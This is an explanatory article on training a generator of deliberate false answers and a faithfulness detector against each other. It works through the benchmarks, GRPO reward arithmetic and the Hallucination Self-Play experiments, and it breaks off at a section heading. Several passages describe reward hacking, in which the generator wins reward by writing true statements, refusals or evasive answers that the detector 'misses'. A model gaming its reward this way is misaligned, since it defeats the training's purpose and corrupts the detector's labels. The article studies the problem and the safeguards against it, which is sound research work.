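# Training a hallucination generator and a faithfulness detector against each other

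## Why a detector needs false examples, and how two models can supply them

Language models often write from documents. A support assistant answers from a manual, a search tool summarises the pages it has found, and many systems retrieve passages before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Having source text makes errors less common but does not eliminate them. A *faithfulness hallucination* is a statement that the source document contradicts or does not support. One remedy is to train a second model, the *detector*, to judge whether a document supports a statement. The detector needs false statements to learn from, and several research groups have trained a third model, the *generator*, to write them on purpose. In the most ambitious version, the two train against each other, with the generator rewarded according to the detector's verdicts and its output used to train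 the detector.

Suppose a document reads: "The Harbour Museum opened in 1962. It closes on Mondays. Children under twelve enter free." A visitor asks a model what to expect, and it could answer in any of these ways.

| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum closes on Mondays, and your eight-year-old gets in free." | Faithful | Both parts follow from the document |
| "The museum closes on Tuesdays." | Contradictory | The document gives Monday |
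| "The museum has a café." | Unsupported | The document does not mention a café |

The café may well exist, but the answer is still a faithfulness hallucination because faithfulness is judged only against the document. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as faithful only if the document fully supports it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large human-labelled collection of model answers, applies the same rule and adds a separate tag for unsupported statements that may be true. Its reason for this rule is that models often get details wrong when they add them from memory, and that memory goes out of date. In *RAGTruth*, unsupported statements were much more common than contradictions, especially in question answering.

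Real cases are less obvious than the museum example. One passage in the collection recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures are taken between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures, which contradicts the passage even though every number in the answer comes from it.

### What a detector does

In its simplest form, a detector takes a document and a claim and labels the claim supported or unsupported. *MiniCheck* (2024) defines the task this way; its models score each pair, and a threshold, 0.5 by default, turns the score into a label. The detector in *FaithLens* (2025) also gives an explanation. Yang and colleagues train theirs to list the exact words that lack support, so that an empty list means "faithful", and one variant writes out its reasoning first. A detector's size also matters because a single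 long answer can contain dozens of facts to check. *MiniCheck* reports a detector of 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

Three numbers measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays low if either one is low. This matters because a detector can get perfect recall by flagging everything. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to check question-answering responses without writing out any reasoning, recall was 88.1% and precision 32.6%. For every 100 hallucinated answers, it flagged 88 of them and about 182 faithful ones. Its F1 was 47.6, while a plain average of precision and recall would be 60.

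Newer and larger models have not solved the problem. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested fourteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on records of AI agents at work in which some steps no longer matched the instructions or the tool results. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, while guessing would score about 50%.

### Why true statements are not enough

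True statements are easy to collect, but a detector cannot in general learn from them alone, as Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

Their proof uses a game between a detector and an adversary. The game has a countable list of possible "worlds", each a set of statements that are true in it. One of them, K, is the actual world, but the detector isn't told which. The adversary gives the detector true statements from K one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every true statement eventually appears. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to a given world, and whether the language model being tested can produce it. G is the set of all statements the model can produce. After each statement from the adversary, the detector guesses whether G is contained in K, which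 would mean that the model never hallucinates. The detector succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues showed that a detector can succeed on a given list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the actual world from true statements alone. E. Mark Gold posed the learner's problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin found the precise condition for solving it in 1980. Each world must contain some finite set of statements that no smaller world inside it fully contains. Very few lists of worlds meet this condition.

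Detection fails for the following list of possible worlds. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world W₁ only statement 1 is true, in W₂ only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on; in one further world every statement is true. The language model under test produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every numbered world but not in the all-true one. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector declares a hallucination, which it eventually must, since the world could be W₁. The adversary then adds statement 2, waits for the detector to declare a hallucination again, adds statement 3, and so on forever. The full stream contains every statement, so it is a valid stream for the all-true world, and in that world the detector has been wrong infinitely many times. The detector fails because true examples can show that a candidate world has too few true statements, but never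 that it has too many.

Labelled false statements remove the difficulty. In the second version of the game, the stream contains every statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector only has to keep the statements labelled false and check whether the language model produces any of them. If the model hallucinates at all, one of its false statements eventually appears in the stream, and the detector is right from then on. This works for every countable list of worlds.

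The theorem makes the idealised assumptions that every statement is clearly true or false, no label is wrong, and the detector has unlimited computing power and time. Its language model doesn't answer prompts, and its detector judges the model as a whole, whereas detectors in this field check a single claim against a document. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether the result would hold with noisy labels. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use false examples but doesn't estimate how much a given number of them would help.

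Much of the benefit of false examples comes from their labels. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives pairs of statements, one true and one false, without being told which is which. With clean data, such a learner can identify strictly fewer kinds of world than one that sees only true statements. Karbasi and colleagues read their result as support for expert human feedback, but their proof requires only that the labels be correct, whoever attaches them. So a machine could supply the false statements if its labels can be trusted.

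### Where the false examples come from

Human labeling is the obvious way to get false examples, but it is expensive. Niu and colleagues paid $25 an hour to annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields. Two annotators read each of the 17,790 responses, and a third review followed when their labels differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on exactly which words were hallucinated 78.8% of the time.

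Annotators also have to read more answers to find each error as models get better. In the question-answering part of the collection, 48 of GPT-4's 989 answers contained a hallucination. With two readers per answer, that is roughly forty readings for each faulty answer found. Errors were even scarcer in *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of hallucinations in scientific peer review, where annotators found 20 in 1,161 real conference reviews. Qiu and colleagues add that natural errors, the ones a model makes when it is meant to answer correctly, occur unpredictably and differ from model to model, so errors collected from one model may not match the next model's well.

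Researchers therefore create errors deliberately, so that they already have the labels. Someone who changes a date in a correct text, for example, knows which date is wrong. *MiniCheck* uses a more elaborate version. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into separate facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes one document that includes all these sentences and others that each leave one out, and checks that the documents with a missing sentence no longer support the claim. This method and a second one, which starts from human-written documents, produced about 14,000 training examples.

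Synthetic errors reflect the procedure that made them, and *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, points out that good performance on them does not necessarily carry over to natural errors. A *static generator*, such as GPT-4 in the *MiniCheck* pipeline, causes a different problem during training because it does not change while the detector learns. Its errors follow fixed patterns, and once the detector has learned these, more errors from the same source are easy to detect. Yang and colleagues argue that detectors trained this way soon reach a plateau. This is partly a mathematical consequence of how the detector learns.

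### Why easy examples stop teaching

Many recent detectors learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method requires an automatic way to check the result, but no example answer for the detector to imitate. The detector receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the known label and 0 if it does not.

The usual algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each example, here a document and a claim, the trainer samples a group of verdicts from the detector, commonly eight. It then compares each reward with the average of its group:

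advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Say six of the eight verdicts are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct verdict has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a group in full agreement offers no contrast between right and wrong answers to learn from.

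If the detector is right on an example with probability p, and the eight samples are independent, the chance of a uniform group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) uses the general form of this formula to choose training problems.

| Chance that one verdict is right | Share of groups of eight with identical rewards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% |
| 95% | 66.3% |
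| 99% | 92.3% |

A detector that is right 95% of the time learns nothing from about two thirds of its practice groups, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for a detector that is right 50% of the time. Higher accuracy also tends to shrink the updates from the remaining groups. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a group with seven right answers and one wrong produces an update about two thirds as large as an evenly split group does, other things being equal.

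These figures assume that every example is equally hard, which is the favourable case. A detector that is always right on nine examples out of ten and right half the time on the tenth also averages 95%, but about 90% of its groups are uniform. On a real set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of uniform groups at 44%.

Examples can also be too hard. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that, with an unsuitable prompt, solved 0.08% of a set of school mathematics problems. At that rate, all eight answers are wrong in 99.4% of groups of eight. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong can still affect the model slightly, because many versions of GRPO include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows that this penalty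 dominates the update on such groups, which keeps the model close to where it started.

A trainer can discard uniform groups and sample more. The DAPO method does this, and in Sha and colleagues' runs it generated 8,256 answers to train on 3,840. But resampling can only find hard examples among those the generator already produces, and with a static generator, fewer of these are hard as the detector improves. The alternative is to make the generator produce harder examples.

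### The loop

Training a detector and a generator in this way is a form of *self-play*, in which two roles, usually started from the same base model, supply each other's training signal. Details vary between projects, but the common scheme is as follows.

1. The generator receives a document, often with a question, and writes false answers that are meant to look supported.
2. A *validity check* tests whether each answer really is an error.
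3. A frozen copy of the detector judges the answers, often several times each. A valid error earns the generator a higher reward the more often the detector misses it, and in some designs nothing if the detector never catches it.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator on these rewards.
5. The trainer freezes the generator and has it write a new batch of errors. Faithful answers go into the batch as well, since otherwise the detector could score perfectly by flagging everything.
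6. The detector trains on this batch against the known labels. The new detector then replaces the frozen copy, and the loop returns to the first step.

The idea of training two networks as opponents comes from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces artificial samples while the other learns to tell them from real ones. The generator in that design learns from gradients that pass through its opponent, whereas the generator in the loop above receives only a score.

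Without the second step, the quickest way for a generator to get an "error" past the detector is to write a true statement. The detector correctly passes it, but the scoring rule counts a miss. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It also damages the detector, because a true statement labelled "false" trains it towards the wrong verdict, whereas an easy example only wastes a group of samples.

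This is somewhat circular, because a perfect validity check would itself be a perfect detector, and nobody would need to train another. To avoid this problem, the check can be given information that the detector will not have in use, such as the correct answer to the question or the original text before somebody altered it. In mathematics, the check can often use an answer key. No ready-made checker exists for free text, so Yang and colleagues, whose loop follows this scheme closely, use the known answers in a question-answering dataset as a rough substitute.

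### What "both improve" can mean

Papers on these loops tend to report that the two models improve together. This can mean several different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A detector trained on planted errors may catch more natural errors, but its accuracy on the generator's own output isn't enough to show this. Testing it requires a set of ordinary model answers with human labels, such as the one Niu and colleagues built. The test should measure precision as well as recall, since the detector may simply have learned to flag more answers, including faithful ones.

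A generator can improve by becoming better at deceiving the detector. The *fooling rate* measures this as the share of valid errors that a given detector misses. The errors must be valid, because true statements would otherwise inflate the figure. The detector must also be the same one before and after. If it is retrained every round, the fooling rate may stay flat while both models improve, or rise because the detector has got worse.

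It can also mean that the model that writes for users has become more faithful. None of the six steps makes that model more faithful, though readers may well assume this is what is meant. The generator practises writing falsehoods, and the detector doesn't write answers. A better detector can help if someone uses it. Niu and colleagues used theirs to reduce hallucinations in the answers of several models, including GPT-4, whose hallucination rate was already low.

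## Hallucination Self-Play: how the two models are trained

*Hallucination Self-Play* tests the loop directly on faithfulness to documents. Yang and colleagues made both a detector and a generator from one small open-weight model and trained the two in turn. They did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters, and with Meta's slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detector and generator exchange only scores and labelled text, not parameters or gradients.

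### Starting the two roles

The generator's reward depends on the detector's verdicts, so the detector has to be reasonably good before the loop begins. Yang and colleagues prepared it in two ways. They trained the plain detector to imitate the human labels in *RAGTruth* by giving it a document and a model's answer and having it list the words that annotators had marked as hallucinated.

The reasoning detector writes out an argument before its list of errors, but *RAGTruth* contains no arguments to imitate. Yang and colleagues sampled several attempts from the base model on each labelled answer, rather than having a larger model write the arguments, as is common. They kept the attempts whose lists covered every word the annotators had marked and trained the model on them, a technique known as rejection sampling. The resulting detector missed many errors but was usually right about the answers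 it flagged. The filter could have led it to flag too much, because, as the paper describes it, an attempt would also pass if it listed many words the annotators hadn't marked along with all the ones they had.

Yang and colleagues did not train the generator before the loop began; they only prompted it. Given a question and some passages, the generator must write a "plausible but incorrect answer" that sounds confident and fluent. It may not copy sentences from the passages, and the false part must be on topic. It may use wrong facts, wrong reasoning or unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues did not prescribe a fixed method, such as changing a date, because they wanted the kinds of error to develop in response to the detector.

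The questions and passages come from *HotpotQA*, a dataset that another team built (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). That team showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, asked for questions that need both, and collected about 113,000 questions with short answers. One question asks which band a member of Mother Love Bone had belonged to earlier, if he died shortly before the band's album "Apple" was due out. According to one paragraph, the singer Andrew Wood died days before that album's planned release. The other paragraph is about *Return to Olympus*, the only album by the band Malfunkshun, and names Wood as its singer, so the answer is Malfunkshun.

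The loop relies on having a known answer for every question to judge whether a supposed error is real. Nobody labels the generator's errors by hand, and in that sense Yang and colleagues fairly describe the two roles as improving "without external supervision". But paid annotators supplied the detector's initial labels, and crowd workers wrote the answers that the loop uses to check the errors.

### The generator's reward

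A frozen copy of the detector judges each of the generator's answers ten times. Its outputs vary, so it may catch an error in some samples and miss it in others. The generator's reward is 1 minus the share of verdicts that catch the error, or 0 if none do.

| Times caught, out of ten | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 |

The highest possible reward is 0.9, for an error that the detector catches exactly once. Yang and colleagues adapted the rule from Absolute Zero, a self-play method for mathematics and code, to get errors that are hard but solvable. If the detector never catches an error, there is no correct verdict on it to reinforce. The supposed error may also be a true statement that the detector was right to pass.

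The rule favours a particular level of difficulty. If the detector catches an error with probability p on each try, independently, the average reward works out as

(1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰

where the second term is the chance of ten misses in a row. This peaks at about 0.70 when p is about 23%. An error that the detector catches half the time earns 0.50 on average, and one that it catches 1% of the time earns less than 0.09. The generator therefore does best with errors that get past the detector about three times in four. The detector would get its largest updates from errors it catches half the time, but the difference is small. With p at 23%, about 13% of its practice groups of eight would contain only wrong verdicts, and the rest would still be useful.

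Each training stage makes one pass through 10,000 examples, in about forty batches of 256. The generator writes eight answers per example so that GRPO can compare them. The detector judges each answer ten times, so one generator stage can require 800,000 verdicts.

### Checking that an error is an error

With this reward alone, the generator could answer the question correctly and still be rewarded when the detector failed to flag the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore reward an answer only if it passes at least one of two automatic tests, called here the answer check and the entity check.

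The answer check is meant to find contradictions. A response passes if it doesn't contain HotpotQA's correct answer. A program searches for the exact words, and the base model then judges whether the response mentions the same thing under another name.

The entity check is meant to find unsupported additions. A standard tagging program from the spaCy software library identifies named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in the question, the passages and the response. A response passes if it contains an entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

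The paper is inconsistent about the reward for an answer that fails both checks. The text describes a penalty, and one version of the formula reverses the sign of the reward, but the explanation beside it limits non-zero rewards to valid errors, which would make the reward zero. Under either reading, such an answer can't earn a positive reward.

These checks still left a way to earn rewards without writing an error. During training, the generator drifted towards refusals and empty answers. A response that avoids the question does not contain the correct answer, so it passes the answer check, and the detector finds nothing false in it. Yang and colleagues added an *evasion penalty* of −1, which overrides the rest of the reward. They identify refusals by keywords and use the base model to classify other answers as evasive or not. Its instructions include an example question about the year of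 death of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. Calling William Crookes a prominent chemist of the mid-nineteenth century counts as evasive, but giving 1905 does not, because it answers the question, although with the wrong year.

The next table applies these rules to six invented answers to the Mother Love Bone question. It assumes that the tagging program and the base model make no mistakes, and that the entity check compares names by their wording.

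| Invented answer | Faithful to the passages? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "His earlier band was Green River." | No, contradicts them | Can earn a reward |
| "Malfunkshun." | Yes | No reward |
| "Malfunkshun, a band from Bainbridge Island." | No, the island is not mentioned | Can earn a reward |
| "Malfunkshun, whose only album came out before he died." | No, it came out afterwards | No reward |
| "Malfunkshun. His later band was from the United States." | Yes | Can earn a reward |
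| "He had sung with another group before that." | Evasive | −1 |

Malfunkshun came from Bainbridge Island, so the third answer is true, but like the museum's café it still counts as a hallucination. The label "hallucinated" is therefore not necessarily wrong when an answer with a new entity is true. By contrast, the passages fully support the United States answer, because one paragraph calls Mother Love Bone an American band. But the words "United States" do not appear in them, so the detector would train on a faithful answer labelled "hallucinated".

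The answer check can fail in a similar way when a response identifies the right thing without naming it. "The band that made *Return to Olympus*" is correct, and only the base model's judgement can stop it from being rewarded. Yes-or-no questions are harder still. *HotpotQA* gives the example of whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. The reply "They come from different countries" is right but does not contain the word "no", and the base model is instructed to check whether the response mentions the same entity, which does not suit a yes-or-no answer. Such answers made up 6% of a sample of 100 from the dataset, so this probably affects a small part of the training data. Most answers are names, dates or numbers, which suit the check better.

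The album answer in the table is a genuine error, but it earns no reward because it gives the correct band and introduces no new name. Many natural errors also introduce no new name, including the ultrasound answer from *RAGTruth*, with its misplaced weeks. *RAGTruth* also gives two examples of unsupported statements, a local officer's name that is absent from the source and a claim that a restaurant accepts credit cards. The officer's name would pass the entity check, but the credit-card claim would not, because it contains no named entity. The paper also separates "evident" errors from "subtle" ones. A subtle error may replace a word with one of different severity or add an inferred opinion, and neither change needs a new name.

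An error of this kind can still earn a reward if the generator also gets the main answer wrong or invents a name elsewhere in the response, but the detector can then reach the right verdict from the more obvious mistake. Training therefore rewards wrong final answers and invented names, but not subtle distortions on their own.

Because GRPO scores answers relative to others in their group, the evasion penalty also changes how strongly the other answers are encouraged or discouraged. Suppose eight answers to one question earn 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and −1, where the −1 is for evasion. The average is about 0.06 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.52, the evasive answer −2.19 and each zero only −0.13. If the evasive answer had earned 0 instead, the best answer would have gotten +2.18 and each zero −0.67. One evasive answer can therefore account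 for much of a group's training signal, and answers in that group that fail the validity checks are hardly discouraged if they score zero.

### Training the detector

The updated generator writes candidate errors for the detector's training set. The previous detector scores them with the same reward, and only those with a positive score go in. These are the errors that passed the checks and that the previous detector caught between one and nine times out of ten.

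The detector gets the usual reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It outputs a list of suspect words, but the reward depends only on whether the list is empty, so a detector that marks the wrong words in a hallucinated answer still gets full reward. Rewarding it for finding the exact words would be stricter, but would require labels showing which words are false. Yang and colleagues judged that a small generator could not reliably both write an error and mark its location, so they asked it only to write the error.

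The set also needs faithful answers, so Yang and colleagues asked the base model to answer strictly from the passages and filtered the results against the known answers. They say the remaining noise was acceptable but give no figure for it. HotpotQA's own answers would be a poor choice because most are a few words long, while a model's answers are usually much longer. A detector trained on them could learn to treat short answers as faithful and long ones as false without reading the passages.

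This filter has the same weakness as the answer check. Suppose the base model, trying to answer correctly, writes that Wood's former band was Malfunkshun but wrongly adds that its only album came out before he died. The filter would keep this response and label it faithful because it contains the correct answer. If the generator writes the same sentence on purpose, it gets no reward. Small false details around a correct main answer can therefore enter training only with the wrong label, unless the response also contains another error. How often this happens depends on how often the base model makes such mistakes, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

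Yang and colleagues ran one round of the loop with the plain detector and three with the reasoning detector. They found that a generator's errors quickly become easy for the detector once it has trained on them, even when the generator has just been updated.

### Why wrong labels collect among the hardest examples

Even a few wrong labels among thousands of generated answers can be a problem, because this kind of loop selects the answers that the detector passes. A good detector passes almost all faithful answers, including those mislabeled as hallucinations, so wrong labels make up a much larger share of the selected examples than of the generator's full output.

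As a hypothetical example, assume that 10% of the generator's supposed errors are actually faithful, and that the detector passes 95% of faithful answers and 20% of real errors. Out of 1,000 supposed errors, the detector passes 95 of the 100 faithful answers and 180 of the 900 real errors. Of the 275 answers that appear to fool the detector, 95 (about 35%) are faithful answers mislabeled as errors.

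If the detector improves until it misses only 5% of real errors, it misses 45 of them but still passes the same 95 faithful answers. Mislabeled answers then make up 68% of those that appear to fool it, although the generator's output has not changed.

| Share of real errors the detector misses | Wrong labels among apparent successes, if 10% of outputs are faithful | The same, if 1% of outputs are faithful |
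|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 5% | 68% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% |

A validity check that is good enough for a weak detector may thus be inadequate for a strong one. Each wrong label can also considerably harm training. Suppose a faithful answer is mislabelled as hallucinated, and the detector correctly passes it seven times out of eight and flags it once. Only the wrong verdict earns a reward, so GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives each of the seven correct verdicts −0.38.

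*Hallucination Self-Play* gives no reward for errors that the detector never catches, which provides some protection. Under the same assumptions, and with ten independent verdicts per answer, about 60% of the secretly faithful answers would never be flagged and so earn nothing. Their share of the total reward would fall from 35% to 16% with the weaker detector, and from 68% to 44% with the stronger one. The protection is greater if the detector is consistent and passes most faithful answers every time. It does not help with faithful answers that look slightly suspicious, because one that the detector wrongly flags about a quarter of the time earns close to the highest reward a real error can get.

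The earlier *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a similar setup, with people in the generator's role. Paid crowd workers wrote statements meant to mislead a model, which had to decide whether a passage supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. If the model's answer differed from the writer's intended label, other people checked whether that label was right. Writers received a bonus only for examples that misled the model and passed this check. The project had three rounds with progressively stronger models, and many of its passages came from HotpotQA.

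In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 29.7% of examples. Disagreements where the checkers confirmed the writer's label made up only 18.3% of all examples, so about 38% of the disagreements went unconfirmed. In the second round, the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, leaving 51% unconfirmed. For the Wikipedia passages in the third round, they were 14.8% and 6.9%, leaving 53%. As the model improved, a growing share of its apparent mistakes turned out to be doubtful examples.

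The comparison is not exact. Checkers sometimes disagree about a statement that has no clear answer, so an unconfirmed label is not always wrong. Nie and colleagues also raised the number of attempts per passage from five to ten after the first round, which may have led tired writers to submit weaker examples. Even so, checkers did not confirm about half of the apparent successes in the later rounds, although the writers had read the passage and stood to earn more for a valid example.

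### What happened without the safeguards

Yang and colleagues tested their safeguards by removing them and training the generator again. They used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and had each version write answers for 500 examples it had not trained on. They counted how many answers earned a positive reward and would therefore have gone to the detector. To see whether the answers were real errors, they checked ten from each version by hand. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from each version's ten answers.

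| Safeguards in place | Real errors among ten read | Range compatible with that count | Answers kept, of 500 | Average reward of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 60% to 98% | 91 | 0.288 |
| Validity checks, no evasion penalty | 7 | 40% to 89% | 277 | 0.333 |
| Evasion penalty, no validity checks | 0 | 0% to 28% | 500 | 1.000 |
| None | 0 | 0% to 28% | 500 | 1.000 |

Without the validity checks, the generator stopped producing hallucinations. None of the ten answers checked was a hallucination, yet all 500 earned a reward. A detector trained on them would have received 500 faithful answers labeled "hallucinated". Ten answers are enough to establish this collapse, because finding no hallucinations among them would be very unlikely if most of the 500 contained real errors.

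Results of nine out of ten and seven out of ten are not enough to show that the evasion penalty improved the quality of the errors, because equally good generators could easily produce both. The number of answers kept is better evidence. It fell from 277 to 91 with the penalty in place, so the generator's output changed substantially. A large number of evasive answers in the version without the penalty would explain the change.

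The full set of safeguards also left only 18% of the answers usable. The other 409 could have failed the checks, been evasive, or been errors that the detector caught every time or never, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many fell into each group. If the ten answers they read are typical of those kept, the full version supplied about 82 real errors and 9 wrong labels, compared with about 194 real errors and 83 wrong labels for the version without the evasion penalty. It is not obvious from these counts which set would train a better detector, and the ablation did not include training one.

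The average reward of 0.288 also gives some idea of how hard the surviving errors were. It means the detector caught them about 71% of the time on average, well above the 23% at which the reward peaks. They were still hard enough to be useful for training.

Yang and colleagues report averages of 1.000, but their published reward formula gives no answer more than 0.9, and they don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the versions without validity checks also lacked the zero reward for answers that the detector never flags. A plainly faithful answer would then receive a reward of 1, and 500 of them would average exactly 1.000, with all 500 kept.

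If that is what happened, the ablation removed two protections at once. With the zero reward still in place, plainly faithful answers would have earned nothing, so the generator would have had to produce faithful answers that the detector occasionally flags. It might still have stopped writing real errors, but probably more slowly and less completely than the table suggests.

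## Hallucination Self-Play: what the experiments show

Yang and colleagues tested their detector on natural errors in two human-labelled collections, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, and its scores rose on both. The largest gain on RAGTruth was in a type of writing that the self-play training did not include. A control with a fixed generator did much worse, although the reason is uncertain.

### Two tests and two kinds of F1

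The RAGTruth test set has 450 prompts, 150 for each of three tasks: answering a question from retrieved passages, summarising a news story, and describing a business from a structured record (data-to-text). Niu and colleagues collected answers from six models, so there are 900 answers per task. Yang and colleagues' published recall percentages are consistent with 160 hallucinated answers in question answering, 204 in summarisation and 579 in data-to-text.

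F1 depends heavily on how common the errors are. A detector that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 30 in question answering and 78 in data-to-text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting RAGTruth results for each task separately, partly because incidental features of the answers may correlate with the labels.

The method of averaging also affects comparisons between detectors. Yang and colleagues take the plain mean of the three tasks' scores, while Niu and colleagues pooled all the answers and computed one score. Their own fine-tuned detector, based on Llama-2-13B, scored 78.7 with pooling, but the plain mean of its three scores is 71.8. Comparing the pooled 78.7 with the newer detectors' plain means would make a good deal of progress look like almost none.

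LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced, combines eleven datasets of claims and source documents. The datasets include summaries, search engine answers, dialogue summaries and a small sample of RAGTruth. The scores below are for a version that Seo, Han and colleagues cleaned in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025). They had four language models judge 1,749 items from fourteen datasets, then checked 344 by hand where a model disagreed with the human label and gave apparently sound reasons. The label was wrong in 117 of these, and another 159 were too ambiguous to label. Correcting the first group and removing the second dropped MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter detector from second place to fifth among the models they compared. The cleaned version has 983 items from the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets, about 90 per dataset.

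LLM-AggreFact scores are *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the hallucinated and faithful labels. RAGTruth's F1 counts only the hallucinated label. Suppose a detector checks 100 answers, 20 of them hallucinated, and flags 20, of which 14 are real errors. Precision and recall are both 70%, so the RAGTruth score is 70. The detector passes the other 80 answers, 74 of them correctly, so its F1 for the faithful label is 92.5. The macro-F1 is then about 81, 11 points above the RAGTruth score for the same verdicts. A detector that scores 74 on RAGTruth and 84 on LLM-AggreFact is therefore not necessarily better at the second test.

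### Three rounds with written reasoning

The detector that writes out its reasoning went through three rounds of self-play. The figures are averages over the three RAGTruth tasks.

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on filtered reasoning | 59.1 | 79.6 | 67.4 | |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 | +2.7 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 | +2.8 |
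| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 | +0.9 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 | +0.5 |

After three rounds, the detector scores 4.2 points higher than one trained by reinforcement learning on human labels, and the first round accounts for two thirds of that gain. Recall rose by 9.3 points while precision fell by 2.4, so the detector finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. The balance between the two differs sharply by task. The next table compares these two detectors, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

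| Task | F1, human labels | F1, round 3 | Additional errors caught | Additional false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 69.7 | 71.1 | 14 of 160 | 19 |
| Summarisation | 68.5 | 70.5 | 6 of 204 | 1 |
| Data-to-text | 72.2 | 81.4 | 93 of 579 | 25 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain in the average comes from data-to-text, even though the self-play examples were all questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and included no business records. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning learned in self-play carries over to other tasks. They may be right, but self-play may instead have mainly made a cautious detector flag more often, which helps most where errors are most common.

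The question-answering results fit the second explanation better. Question answering is the task closest to what the loop trained on, but it improved least. The detector caught 14 more errors but raised 19 more false alarms, and flagging answers more readily could have a similar effect. In data-to-text, the detector caught nearly four more errors for each additional false alarm, which is a good ratio even for a task where most answers are faulty. Separating better judgement from greater readiness to flag would require comparing the detectors at the same false-alarm rate. One way to do this is to sample several verdicts on each answer and adjust how many must flag it before it counts as an error.

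A labelling convention specific to this dataset may also have held the detector back at the start. Some of the business records have empty fields, and models often treat an empty field as a "no", for example by writing that a restaurant has no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues labelled such statements as hallucinations. A detector that imitates thousands of labels would learn this rule, but one that reasons its way to a verdict might well find the statements reasonable. HotpotQA has nothing comparable, so self-play could not have taught the rule directly.

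The later gains are too small to rely on. The number of question-answering errors caught went from 119 to 115 and then to 122 between rounds. The test set has only 160 such errors, so a recall of 76% has a sampling uncertainty of about plus or minus seven percentage points. Comparing two detectors on the same answers is more precise, but a half-point change in the average could easily disappear in a second run. The summarisation score fell in the last round, from 71.4 to 70.5. The difference between round 3 and the human-label detector is more convincing, because the scores on all three tasks changed in the same direction and one changed substantially.

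The rows of the first table also differ in training time, because each round trains the detector on another 10,000 examples. A fair baseline for round 3 would be a detector trained for as many additional steps on human labels, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

Yang and colleagues compare the small detector's final average of 74.3 with 74.5 for GPT-4o when it also writes out its reasoning. This is a respectable result for a model of seven billion parameters, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now old. The small detector is 8.8 points ahead in question answering, while GPT-4o is ahead by 4.1 in summarisation and 5.2 in data-to-text. The small detector was trained on RAGTruth's labels and so could learn its conventions, whereas GPT-4o had only a prompt. If that was the prompt printed in the paper, it contained no worked examples. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked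 examples improved all but one of the twelve general-purpose models they tried, so GPT-4o could probably score higher.

### One round without written reasoning

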